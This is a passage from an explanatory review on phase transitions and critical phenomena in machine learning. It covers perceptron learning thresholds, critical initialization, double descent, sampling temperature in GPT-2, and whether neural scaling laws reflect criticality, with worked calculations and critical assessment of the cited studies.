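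GAMP starts with little overlap and stops at the first fixed point it reaches. Between α ≈ 1.249 and α ≈ 1.493, this is the partial overlap, although the peak at q = 1 is higher. Above 1.493 the lower peak disappears, and GAMP recovers the teacher. Barbier and colleagues call the range between these two values the hard phase. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to think that none exists. The threshold of 1.493 for GAMP follows from proven results plus numerical evaluation, but the claim that it applies to every efficient algorithm is a conjecture.

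The thresholds depend heavily on the kind of teacher:

| Teacher | Perfect generalization possible from | GAMP achieves it from |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weighted sum, weights ±1 | α ≈ 1.249 | α ≈ 1.493 |
| Whether the sum's size exceeds a cutoff, weights ±1 | α = 1 | α ≈ 1.566 |
| Sign of the weighted sum, some weights zero and the rest from a bell curve | No threshold; error falls smoothly | No threshold; GAMP is optimal throughout |

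The second row is for a cutoff that makes the two labels equally common. Between α = 1 and about 1.36, the examples determine this teacher completely, yet GAMP does no better than guessing. Barbier and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this task. It learned the rule only approximately and needed far more examples than GAMP did.

The third row differs from the first only in the distribution of the weights, and it has no phase transition. The jump at α = 1.249 therefore arises because the student is restricted to weights of exactly +1 or −1, and is not a general property of perceptrons or of learning from examples. A network trained by gradient descent usually has continuous weights, so there is no reason to expect it to jump at the same α.

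### Replacing real inputs with Gaussian ones

Most of these results also assume that the components of the input are independent random numbers, which is not true of images or text. Gaussian universality theorems relax this assumption. A perceptron uses its input only through a weighted sum. If the sum has many terms and no small group of them dominates, its distribution is close to a bell curve, which is determined by its mean and variance. Replacing the actual inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same means and correlations then leaves the large-d result unchanged.

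Nakajima and Sun proved that the binary perceptron's threshold is the same whether the input components are drawn from a bell curve or are randomly ±1. *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022) proves that the lowest achievable training error depends on the inputs only through their correlations, for models with a fixed number of trained neurons and a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d. The theorem covers some inputs that have already passed through a layer of random weights, and does not require the problem to be convex.

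Gaussian universality preserves the error curve itself, including the position of any threshold, but is not a statement about critical exponents. In physics, by contrast, universality means that systems share critical exponents but not critical temperatures.

Replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones can also fail. Suppose the inputs form two clusters, centred at opposite points. If a student's weights point along the line between the centres, its weighted sum has two peaks, while Gaussian inputs with the same correlations would produce only one. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies when the replacement fails. Clusters are common in real data, so anyone who applies a threshold derived for Gaussian inputs to a real dataset has to check that it holds there.

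### Wide networks and attention

A perceptron has no hidden neurons, so it cannot learn its own features. If a network has one hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to d, its number of weights grows as d², and the interesting transitions occur when the number of examples also grows as d². *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) analyses such networks and finds two phases. With fewer examples, the student partly predicts the teacher's outputs without recovering the teacher's neurons, and its error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's inner weights. The student can specialize when there are more examples, meaning its neurons align with the teacher's.

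The first phase is called the universal phase, which gives "universal" yet another meaning. Each phase required a separate assumption about the replicas, so the two phases and the boundary between them are predictions, not theorems. For some teachers, experiments deviated slightly but noticeably from the theory near the transition. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with several layers.

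In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026), the student learns the teacher's features one after another, each with a jump in its overlap. These jumps would be a series of first-order transitions in the amount of data. The derivation is heuristic and supported by numerical checks. Like the perceptron results, it concerns the best possible student, which knows what kind of network produced the labels.

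*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) brings the approach closer to language models. It calculates how probable each attention pattern is for a Bayesian learner, starting with a single layer of simplified, linear attention. When the system is large, two order parameters determine the most probable pattern. As the amount of training data grows, they go through phase transitions, and a copy head emerges. An induction head's last step is also to copy a token from earlier in the text. The theory has a control parameter, which Olsson and colleagues' training curves lacked.

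The calculation identifies the pattern that the data and the learner's initial assumptions favour. By design, it does not address whether an optimizer reaches that pattern. In the toy model of superposition, gradient descent never made the switch that was clearest in the Bayesian distribution. The prediction for copy heads could be tested by training many attention networks to convergence on different amounts of data and checking whether the head appears at the predicted amount, and more sharply in larger networks.

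## Critical points at initialization, at the interpolation threshold and in sampling

In the perceptron and attention calculations, transitions occur as the amount of training data varies. A deep network also has a critical point before it is trained on any data, and researchers can calculate some of the critical exponents exactly.

### Signals in an untrained network

Training starts from random weights. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) analyzes how a network with such weights changes the difference between two similar inputs. In a very wide network, each neuron adds up many independent random contributions, so averages over a layer are almost perfectly predictable. Whether a small difference between the inputs grows or shrinks then depends on one number, χ, the average factor by which a layer multiplies the square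 of the difference's size.

If χ is below 1, the difference shrinks, and the signals from any two inputs converge in the deep layers. If χ is above 1, the signals from even nearly identical inputs move apart. Poole and colleagues call these the ordered and chaotic phases. The control parameter is the weight variance (the variance of a single weight times the number of inputs its neuron receives). The order parameter comes from the correlation between the two signals in the deep layers, which is 1 in the ordered phase and less than 1 in the chaotic phase.

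After l layers, the squared difference has changed by a factor of χ^l, which is e^(−l/ξ) in the ordered phase, with

ξ = 1/|ln χ|.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that this depth scale diverges at χ = 1. For the ReLU activation function, χ is half the weight variance, because ReLU passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so on average half the neurons pass a difference on.

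| Weight variance | χ | Depth scale ξ, in layers | Squared size of a tiny difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.5% |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 8% |
| 1.98 | 0.99 | 99.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | Infinite | 100% |

Close to 2, halving the distance to the critical variance doubles the depth scale, so the exponent is 1.

The same χ governs training. The gradient, which determines how each weight changes, is computed backwards from the output, and in a network of constant width each layer multiplies its squared size by χ. In a 50-layer ReLU network with a weight variance of 1.8, the squared size at the first layers is therefore only 0.5% of its value at the output. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on two sets of small images and found that training worked as long as the depth was not much greater than the depth scale.

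They also found that even a tiny amount of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removes the critical point. Two copies of the same input lose different neurons, so they can never stay identical. Similarly, a weak external field smooths a magnet's continuous transition into a crossover.

### Exponents and universality classes

*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) compares the ordered phase to what physicists call an absorbing state, which a system can enter but cannot leave. Once two signals are identical in one layer, they stay identical in every later one. An epidemic that has died out is also in an absorbing state, because a disease with no carriers cannot return.

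Let ρ be 1 minus the correlation between the two signals. For an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation function such as tanh, near the critical point and at large depth l,

dρ/dl = aτρ − κρ²,

where τ is the distance from the critical point and a and κ depend on the details of the network. If τ is positive, ρ settles at aτ/κ, so the order parameter vanishes with exponent β = 1. It approaches its final value over about 1/(a|τ|) layers, which gives the depth scale an exponent of 1 as well. At τ = 0, ρ falls as 1/(κl). In one of their tanh networks κ is 0.233, so ρ is still about 0.04 after 100 layers.

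Saxe and colleagues' equation for a deep linear network has the same form, but its growth rate is always positive. Here the growth rate changes sign at τ = 0, which makes this a phase transition rather than a growth curve. We can learn little about neural networks from the exponents, because almost any smooth equation for a non-negative quantity that starts to grow from zero gives the same values.

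Tamai and colleagues also tested networks of finite width n. The finite width adds a term −(μ/n)ρ to the equation, so even at the critical point ρ eventually decays exponentially, over about n/μ layers, or about 600 for a width of 400 and their fitted μ of 0.66. When they multiplied ρ by n and plotted it against l/n, the curves for widths from 50 to 400 coincided, which is finite-size scaling as physicists use the term.

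Other activation functions have other exponents. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin sort them into universality classes by how a signal's size changes with depth at criticality. ReLU belongs to the scale-invariant class. Doubling its input doubles its output, and at a weight variance of 2, without biases (constants added to each neuron's input), a signal keeps its size through any number of layers. In the class that contains tanh and sine, the signal slowly shrinks. Without biases, the critical variance for tanh is 1, and a layer turns a small squared size q into about q − 2q², so q is roughly 1/(2l) after l layers. For sine it is roughly 1/l. The two functions have the same exponent but different factors in front, which is consistent with belonging to the same universality class.

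Convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input only from a small neighbourhood, seem to behave differently again. Tamai and colleagues place them in the directed percolation class, named after a model of fluid seeping through a porous material in one direction. The simple theory holds for a network with infinitely many channels, each with its own set of filters. A finite number of channels adds random variation that is relevant in the renormalization sense, so it changes the exponents.

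| Network at its critical point | ρ falls with depth as | Ten times the depth divides ρ by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh or sine | l⁻¹ | 10 | Calculated for infinite width |
| Fully connected, ReLU without biases | l⁻² | 100 | Calculated for infinite width |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional input | l^(−0.16) | 1.4 | Directed percolation exponents |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional input | l^(−0.45) | 2.8 | Directed percolation exponents |

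The evidence for the last two rows is weaker. Tamai and colleagues rescaled their curves using the known exponents for directed percolation and chose the critical weight setting that made the curves overlap, rather than measuring the exponents independently. In the one-dimensional case, that setting was about 1% higher than the infinite-channel value. Some curves still tilt away from the others, which they attribute to two signals almost never becoming exactly identical. The overlap shows that the data are compatible with directed percolation. Fitting the exponents freely would show how many other values are also compatible.

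Initializing a network at criticality is also not enough to make it generalize. According to Tamai and colleagues, the product of κ and the network's depth has to lie in a suitable range. If the product is too small, the network hardly distinguishes between inputs and trains slowly. If it is too large, the network treats all pairs of different inputs alike and generalizes poorly. But κ varies among networks in the same universality class, so an engineer cannot work out the right depth from the class alone.

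The results do not apply directly to language models either, because transformers have skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged. Tamai and colleagues suggest that these connections may push signals back out of the absorbing state.

### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Least-squares regression, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error, shows what happens there. Suppose there are n examples, each with p independent input features of equal variance, and the labels contain random noise of variance σ². The model has one weight per feature, so g = p/n is the ratio of parameters to examples.

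Below g = 1, if the true rule is linear in these features, the average training error is σ²(1 − g). Above g = 1 it is zero. The variance term, which is the part of the test error that comes from fitting noise, is for large n

σ²g/(1 − g) below g = 1, and σ²/(g − 1) above it.

With σ² = 1, this is 1 at g = 0.5, 9 at g = 0.9 and 99 at g = 0.99. Above the threshold, it falls from 10 at g = 1.1 to 1 at g = 2 and 0.11 at g = 10. It diverges at the threshold, g = 1, with exponent 1.

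At the threshold, exactly one set of weights fits all the examples, noise included. Some combination of features usually hardly varies in the training data, and the model needs huge weights on that combination to reproduce the noise. The model then makes very inaccurate predictions for new inputs that vary more along it. Above the threshold, many sets of weights fit, and the formula applies to the smallest of them, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

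This explains double descent. Test error first falls as a model grows, because a very small model lacks features it needs. The error rises as the model nears the interpolation threshold and the variance term comes to dominate, then falls again beyond the threshold. Whether the second descent goes lower than the first depends on how much the extra features help.

By the physicist's criteria, the threshold is a continuous transition with the training error as order parameter. The variance term corresponds to a magnet's susceptibility because it measures how strongly the fitted model responds to noise in the labels. The singularity occurs even at finite size. If the inputs follow a bell curve, the exact average of the variance term is σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p below n − 1, so with 100 examples it is infinite at 99 parameters. A typical dataset still gives a finite error, but rare ones give errors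 so large that the average diverges. The singularity comes from exact minimization, as in Gu and colleagues' capacity theory, and weight decay smooths it into a finite peak.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that the double descent peak depends on how one penalizes or measures a model's complexity and on how well the training data represent the variation in the test data. They conclude that double descent is not evidence of emergence. This seems right, because linear regression has a sharp threshold with exact exponents but develops no new internal organization there.

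Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Mario Geiger, Stefano Spigler and colleagues compare the interpolation threshold to jamming, in which grains suddenly form a rigid solid as they are packed more tightly. Each training example is a constraint, and an example the network has not yet fitted corresponds to two overlapping grains. A network with enough parameters can satisfy every constraint, as loose grains can move apart, but one with too few will violate some constraints whatever its weights. The analogy explains why a network with many more parameters than constraints rarely gets stuck during training, but it only covers fitting the training examples, which a network can do without generalizing.

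In their 2025 American Physical Society talk, *Statistical Mechanics of Double Descent in Deep Learning*, Li and Goldenfeld presented a mean-field theory of how networks train, for finite and infinite systems. They report a data collapse and critical exponents for linear regression. A nonlinear network would be a harder test of the theory, because no simple formula gives the answer in advance.

### Sampling temperature

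The strongest claim of a phase transition in a working language model concerns its sampling temperature T. Before choosing a token, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. Two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 have about 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Small models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and write nonsense at high ones.

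Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models*, generated 320,000 texts at each temperature T with the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). They replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts a proper noun further on. At T = 0.3, this correlation levelled off at a positive value as the distance between the positions grew. At T = 1, it fell as a power of the distance. At T = 1.7, it also seemed to follow a power law, but it was weaker in later parts of the text.

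Nakaishi and colleagues' main test uses the integrated correlation, which is the text length N times the variance across texts in the share of proper nouns. It is a true counterpart of the susceptibility and includes the factor of system size that Bi and colleagues' measure of grokking lacks. If distant parts of a text are unrelated, the variance shrinks as 1/N and the integrated correlation levels off. If each text gets stuck in its own loop, some texts keep a higher share of proper nouns than others, and the integrated correlation grows in proportion to N. In texts of lengths up to 512, the integrated correlation kept growing at temperatures below about T = 1 and levelled off at higher ones, so they place the critical temperature near 1.

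They found similar behaviour in a Japanese GPT-2 model and in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. They did not estimate a full set of critical exponents or assign the transition to a universality class. Arnold and colleagues also saw changes near T = 1 for many prompts, but the effect of temperature depended strongly on the prompt.

At T = 1 a model's output most closely resembles its training text, and correlations in ordinary text fall roughly as a power of distance. A good model should therefore show a power law at T = 1 even if there is no transition there, so the power law alone does not establish a transition.

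In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) used an artificial language in which a branching tree of rules generates each text. This let them calculate the exact probability of every next token and then change the temperature. The correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, and its exponent changed smoothly. At high temperatures, though, noise left as few as three points for fitting the power law.

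They explain the power law with a simpler tree of spins. Two tokens a distance r apart in the text are about 2 log₂ r links apart in the tree. If each link multiplies the correlation by q, the correlation between the tokens is r^(2 log₂ q). With q = 0.9, it is 0.35 at a distance of 32 and 0.12 at a distance of 1,024. A power law can therefore come from the branching structure of language, without a critical temperature.

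The tree of spins also complicates Nakaishi and colleagues' main test. Each token at the bottom of the tree has 2^(k−1) others at a distance of 2k links, so each step up the tree contributes 2q² times as much to the integrated correlation as the step before. The sum keeps growing with the length of the text if q is above 0.71 and levels off if q is below that. This change happens at a definite temperature, although the correlation follows a power law on both sides and the tree has no ordered phase at any temperature above zero. The plateau at T = 0.3 is better evidence of order in GPT-2, because neither the tree of spins nor Kühn and Rosenow's grammar produces a plateau.

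Even this order cannot last forever in a real model. GPT-2 has a fixed context window, so the number of possible contexts is finite, and at any temperature above zero every token keeps some probability. The model will therefore eventually leave any loop, and the correlations must die away in a long enough text. Nakaishi and colleagues accept that a true transition requires the model and its training texts to grow without limit and the context window to be longer than the text. A direct test would compare otherwise similar models with increasingly long windows, to see whether the texts stay in their loops for longer and whether the change near T = 1 gets sharper.

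A transition can occur in other kinds of language model even with a fixed window. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) simulated a random grammar whose rules depend on the surrounding symbols. They found a transition even when the rules referred only to a context of constant length, regardless of sentence length. They conclude that such transitions come from the nature of language itself, which is a strong conclusion to draw from random rules. Their model is also a grammar, so the result does not show that a network generating text from left to right has a transition.

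Language models do well on practical tasks below the supposed critical temperature, which matters for the debate about emergent abilities. Nakaishi and colleagues suggest that models do well there because the answers end before the text becomes repetitive. Changing the temperature also leaves the weights unchanged, so we cannot infer from a transition at T = 1 when or how a model learned to add. The critical weight variance concerns the network before training, when it has no abilities. The interpolation threshold involves a trained model, but a model can cross it by memorizing random labels.

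## Whether power-law scaling is a sign of criticality

A language model's loss also follows power laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these neural scaling laws in their work on a model called Chinchilla. Their formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

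L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because text is partly unpredictable. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens takes four times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.94.

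Studies agree more on the power-law form than on its exponents. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as computation to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as computation to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5. A hundredfold increase in computation would therefore mean 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data by Kaplan's exponents, but about ten times as much of each by Hoffmann's. Barkeshli and colleagues roughly reproduced both results with two-layer transformers, and most of the difference came from whether they counted the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

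Different teams can also get different exponents from the same experiments. Liu and Gore (2026) point out in *Neural Scaling Universality* that Hoffmann and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28, but a later team's refit gave 0.37. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes 12 times as much data with the first exponent and 6.5 times with the second.

### From a power law to a critical point

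Power-law scaling does not by itself show that a network is at a critical point. The two are easy to connect because a power law has no built-in scale, and neither do correlations in a magnet at its critical temperature. For example, with an exponent of α = 0.347, ten times the parameters cut the size-dependent part of the loss by a factor of 2.2, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion.

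Power-law scaling alone does not show that a system is at a critical point, because many systems without one also produce power laws. For example, the fraction of heads in n fair coin tosses typically differs from one half by an amount proportional to n^(−1/2). In a magnet, correlations follow a power law only at the critical temperature. Slightly above it, they decay exponentially beyond the correlation length. Evidence for criticality in a network would therefore be a control parameter with one special value, and a scale that diverges as the parameter approaches that value.

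Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish the power laws near a phase transition from scale invariance in general. They treat scale invariance as the baseline and look for emergence where the scaling breaks, so that different exponents describe a system at different sizes. By their criterion, a power law that continues unchanged from small models to large ones is not evidence that the larger ones have reorganized.

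A short calculation produces a scaling law with no critical point at all. Suppose that data vary along many independent directions, and that the variance along the k-th direction is k^−(1+a), where a is positive. A model of size N learns the first N directions perfectly and ignores the others. Its loss is the variance it misses:

(N+1)^−(1+a) + (N+2)^−(1+a) + … ≈ N^(−a)/a.

With a = 1, the loss is about 0.095 for 10 directions, 0.00995 for 100 and 0.001 for 1,000. Every positive a gives a power law, without tuning to a critical value. The directions do not interact, and the model has no phases. The data may come from a critical system, but the criticality would then be a property of the data.

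The same spectrum gives a power law in the amount of data. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) study very wide networks trained with noise of strength κ on P examples. Such a network learns a direction only if the direction's variance, as weighted by the network's architecture, exceeds κ/P. The number of directions it learns therefore grows as P^(1/(1+a)), and if the target's variance follows the same spectrum, the loss falls as P^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 1, quadrupling the number of examples doubles the number of directions learned and halves the loss.

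Peraza Coppola and colleagues come closest to giving the scaling law a critical point. They write the probability of a network's outputs in the form physicists use for a magnet, with P/κ in place of the distance from the critical temperature. They call the directions the network has not yet learned "critical". In this analogy, the critical point is at P/κ = 0, where the network has learned nothing, and more data move the network further from it. The system has no built-in scale at that point because the calculation assumes a power-law spectrum.

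They do find a weak kind of universality. As the data grow, a particular interaction between the directions matters less, and networks that differed on small datasets behave increasingly like one simple, non-interacting model. But they write that nobody has a precise notion of "scale" for data or models. Their renormalization equations also have no conventional version of the fixed point that governs three-dimensional magnets.

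*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), by Shu, Jia and colleagues, connects scaling and criticality more directly. They conclude that emergent intelligence occurs only in a "critical case", where a number describing how far a block of layers can stretch the difference between two inputs equals 1. This resembles the condition for critical initialization. They treat scaling laws as the rate at which a model approaches its limit for infinite size, data and training, but a rate of convergence doesn't require a critical point, as the coin tosses show. They also find that the model approaches its limit exponentially in the number of training steps, whereas a magnet at its critical temperature relaxes only as a power of time. Their critical case is a borderline condition for the limit to exist, not a critical point in the physicist's sense.

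### Surfaces, spectra and skills

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explain the exponent by the geometry of the data. They assume that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, which a model with N parameters divides into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the model fits a linear approximation in each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared, so its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 1/3 would mean d is 12. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens do not obviously lie on a surface.

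Yasaman Bahri and colleagues derived scaling laws from spectra, as did Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully. Their models are linear, like the one in the calculation above, but can use features more complicated than the raw data. Natural images have power-law spectra. Liu and Gore accept the mathematics but think nobody has properly established the link between linear regression and training a real language model.

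Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) replace directions with skills. In their model, the k-th most common skill appears with frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a network learns the more common skills first. By the same arithmetic, the loss again falls as N^(−a), where N is now the number of skills the network can hold. The network learns each skill all at once, but the N-th skill removes only about a/N of the remaining reducible loss. With a = 0.5, the 1,000th skill removes about 0.05% of it, so the sudden gains add up to a smooth curve.

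The accounts based on spectra and skills both predict that if the size exponent is a, the data exponent should be a/(1+a). A size exponent of 0.347 therefore implies a data exponent of 0.26. This is close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported but far from the refitted 0.37, so whether the evidence supports the prediction depends on which fit one trusts.

### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

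Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power-law scaling requires a power law in the data. They placed about 53,000 links at random among 8,192 nodes and generated random walks on this graph, with each step equally likely to follow any of the current node's links. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in a walk. Nothing in these data follows a power law. The number of links per node stays close to its average of 13, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. Random graphs of this kind have a critical point, the percolation threshold, but it lies at an average of one link per node.

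The loss still followed power laws, with a mean exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The obvious way to learn the walk is to count how often each step occurs, which would make the excess loss fall as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. The transformers' loss fell more slowly than that as data increased, so counting does not explain their data exponent.

To check the power laws, Barkeshli and colleagues compared them with exponential curves that level off. On this graph, the power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller than the exponential's for model size and 24 times smaller for data. They state that the error for data was 50 to 100 times smaller in every case, but the average errors they list for four-layer transformers on web text differ by a factor of only about 6.

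The experiment shows that a scaling law can arise without power-law data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws could still develop in the network's internal activity during training. They also warn that the scaling law for model size may partly reflect how well people train small models. Small networks can often represent a better solution than the one training finds, so a perfect training method for each size might remove the power law altogether.

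### Do the exponents define universality classes?

In physics, systems in one universality class share the same exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues tested how far exponents depend on the data by training two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. They also used text written by small transformers and real web text:

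| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

They describe the size exponent as falling steadily as the data become more complex, but most of the fall happens in one step, between the bigram text and the one-layer transformer's text, and the last two values are indistinguishable. Even so, the range of exponents is much too wide for a single universality class. The exponent also changes with the size of the graph. It was 0.67 instead of 1.03 on a random graph with only about 1,000 nodes, although in a strict universality class a larger sample of the same kind of system would have the same exponent.

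Training details that should not matter also seem to affect the size exponent. The web-text networks in the table used maximal update parameterization, a scheme that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to a network's width. With the standard scheme, the size exponent was 0.35. The two experiments also differed in batch size and context length, so the scheme may not explain all of the difference in the exponent.

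Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, found more regularity across architectures. They predict the data exponent by measuring how fast the correlation between two tokens in the text fades with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and they report that it closely matches the results for both GPT-2 and LLaMA style models on two collections of text. This regularity is weaker than a universality class with fixed exponents, because the exponent depends on the text even though it is the same for the two network designs.

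Liu and Gore make the stronger claim. They propose that current language models form a universality class in which data and architecture change only the coefficients of the scaling laws. They give each exponent its own mechanism:

- With training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the loss falls with exponent 1/3. The softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, makes the gradients fade as the predictions become more definite.
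- With width, it falls with exponent 1, because a network packs more features than it has dimensions and they interfere less in a wider network.
- With depth, it also falls with exponent 1, because many layers do similar work and their errors average out.

The familiar laws then follow by arithmetic. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 times the width squared times the depth. When a model has the best shape, its width and depth grow in proportion, so the reducible part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent for data is also 1/3, because each training step normally uses new text. If parameters and data each grow as the square root of computation, the reducible loss falls as computation to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the computation.

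The evidence is strongest for training time, where fits to four Pythia models gave exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 when Liu and Gore left the exponent free. For width and depth, they fixed the exponents in advance and fitted three coefficients to only six Pythia models, which they accept is less conclusive. They found that fits to two other model families agreed with their formulas, but they call the universality class a hypothesis that needs more verification.

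Liu and Gore also suggest how their view could be reconciled with the data-based theories. They say the statistics of language predict a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which agrees with early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. In their account, the steeper law applies later, once the predictions are concentrated. Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks do not directly test the later law, because about 13 next steps are always equally likely. The exponent of 0.41 for web text is a more relevant difficulty, though two-layer networks may be too small for the formula to apply.

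Even if Liu and Gore are right, their universality class would not need a critical point. Their exponents come from softmax, interference and averaging, none of which requires tuning a parameter to a special value.

### Training curves that collapse

The result that looks most like critical physics comes from Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and on chess games, each for roughly the number of tokens that makes the best use of computation. For each model, they subtracted the irreducible loss, then divided the loss and the computation by their final values. The curves for different sizes coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes differed less, for up to the last half of training, than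 those for two runs of the same model with different random seeds.

Physicists look for this kind of collapse in finite-size scaling. Here, however, it follows from ordinary power laws. Suppose that after t tokens a model with p parameters has a reducible loss of t^(−μ) + p^(−ν). The best use of computation balances the two terms, so that at the end of training the first is ν/μ times the second. If μ and ν are equal, the two terms are equal at the end. After a fraction x of the training, the loss divided by its final value is

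(x^(−μ) + 1)/2.

The number of parameters cancels, so with μ = 1/3, every model's reducible loss is 1.5 times its final value after an eighth of its training. This sum of power laws fitted Qiu and colleagues' image models well when the learning rate was constant.

The collapse requires some tuning. In the chess experiment, Qiu and colleagues scaled the number of training tokens as the number of parameters to the power 1.02, and the collapse broke down when they used 1.2 instead. But this tuning balances two sources of error. The loss is the same sum of power laws on either side of the balance, and there is no phase transition. The sensitivity is useful in practice because it can reveal a badly chosen learning rate even when the final losses look almost the same.

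Qiu and colleagues call the shared curve universal because it does not depend on model size, but changing the dataset, architecture, training algorithm or learning-rate schedule changes the curve. In physics, different materials in the same universality class share scaling functions, so by that standard each training recipe would be its own class.

### Standards for a power-law claim

Claims about power laws have a poor reputation among statisticians. In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman showed that a straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law, and asked researchers to test the fit and compare it with rival curves. In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter added a rule of thumb that the line should span at least two orders of magnitude on both axes, and also asked for a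 mechanism that explains it.

Scaling laws usually don't meet the rule that a power law should span two orders of magnitude on both axes. The Pythia models span more than two in size, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. But with an exponent of 0.347, the reducible loss falls only about sixfold over that range. For it to fall a hundredfold, the largest model would need nearly 600,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qiu and colleagues' transformers span less than one order of magnitude in size.

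The irreducible loss, E, causes a further problem because it can't be measured directly. In Barkeshli and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla formula, a model with 100 million parameters and unlimited data has a loss of 2.61, and one with 10 billion parameters has a loss of 1.98. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.347, because E has not been subtracted. Unless E is subtracted, a true scaling law should look curved on such a graph. Leaving out E changed the exponent for the Pythia models by nearly a factor of two, and Barkeshli and colleagues expect that an exponent of 0.07 published in 2020 is too low for the same reason.

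Power-law fits have been compared with weak alternatives. An exponential in model size completes nearly all of its decline within about a tenfold range of sizes, so a power law easily fits better over a wider range. A logarithm, a stretched exponential or a sum of two power laws would be harder to distinguish from a single power law.

The specific tests that Clauset and colleagues designed are for independent draws from a probability distribution, such as the sizes of many cities, and do not apply to loss curves. A loss curve consists of a few measurements at sizes the experimenter chose, so one has to fit a function to them, and the result depends on what one assumes about the errors. Successive points from one training run are not independent. The errors are also lopsided, because a badly chosen learning rate can only raise a model's loss above the best achievable value.

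Their concern about where a power law begins does apply to language models. Liu and Gore leave out the smallest Pythia models and the Chinchilla runs with the least training because they say the law holds only for large, well-trained models. This is reasonable, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that even the Chinchilla exponents change noticeably with the range of data fitted. The usual confidence intervals for these exponents do not include this uncertainty.

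Prediction is a better test for a loss curve. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a random 80% of the Chinchilla measurements and predicted the rest. A small neural network, which assumes no power law, had about half the mean squared error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. But because the split was random, most of the held-out models were within the size range of the fitted ones. Developers need to predict the loss of models larger than any they have trained, so a fair test would hold out the largest models.

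Too many mechanisms could explain scaling laws, and Barkeshli and colleagues' graphs could help to choose between them. They drew the weights of the links from a distribution with an adjustable exponent, which made some steps of the walk more likely than others. At the one setting they report, the probabilities still did not follow a power law, and the loss exponents barely changed. At higher settings, the probabilities do follow one. If the loss inherits its exponents from the data, the loss exponents should then change with the setting. Under Liu and Gore's hypothesis, only the coefficients should change once the predictions are concentrated enough. Barkeshli and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

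## Universal features and universality classes

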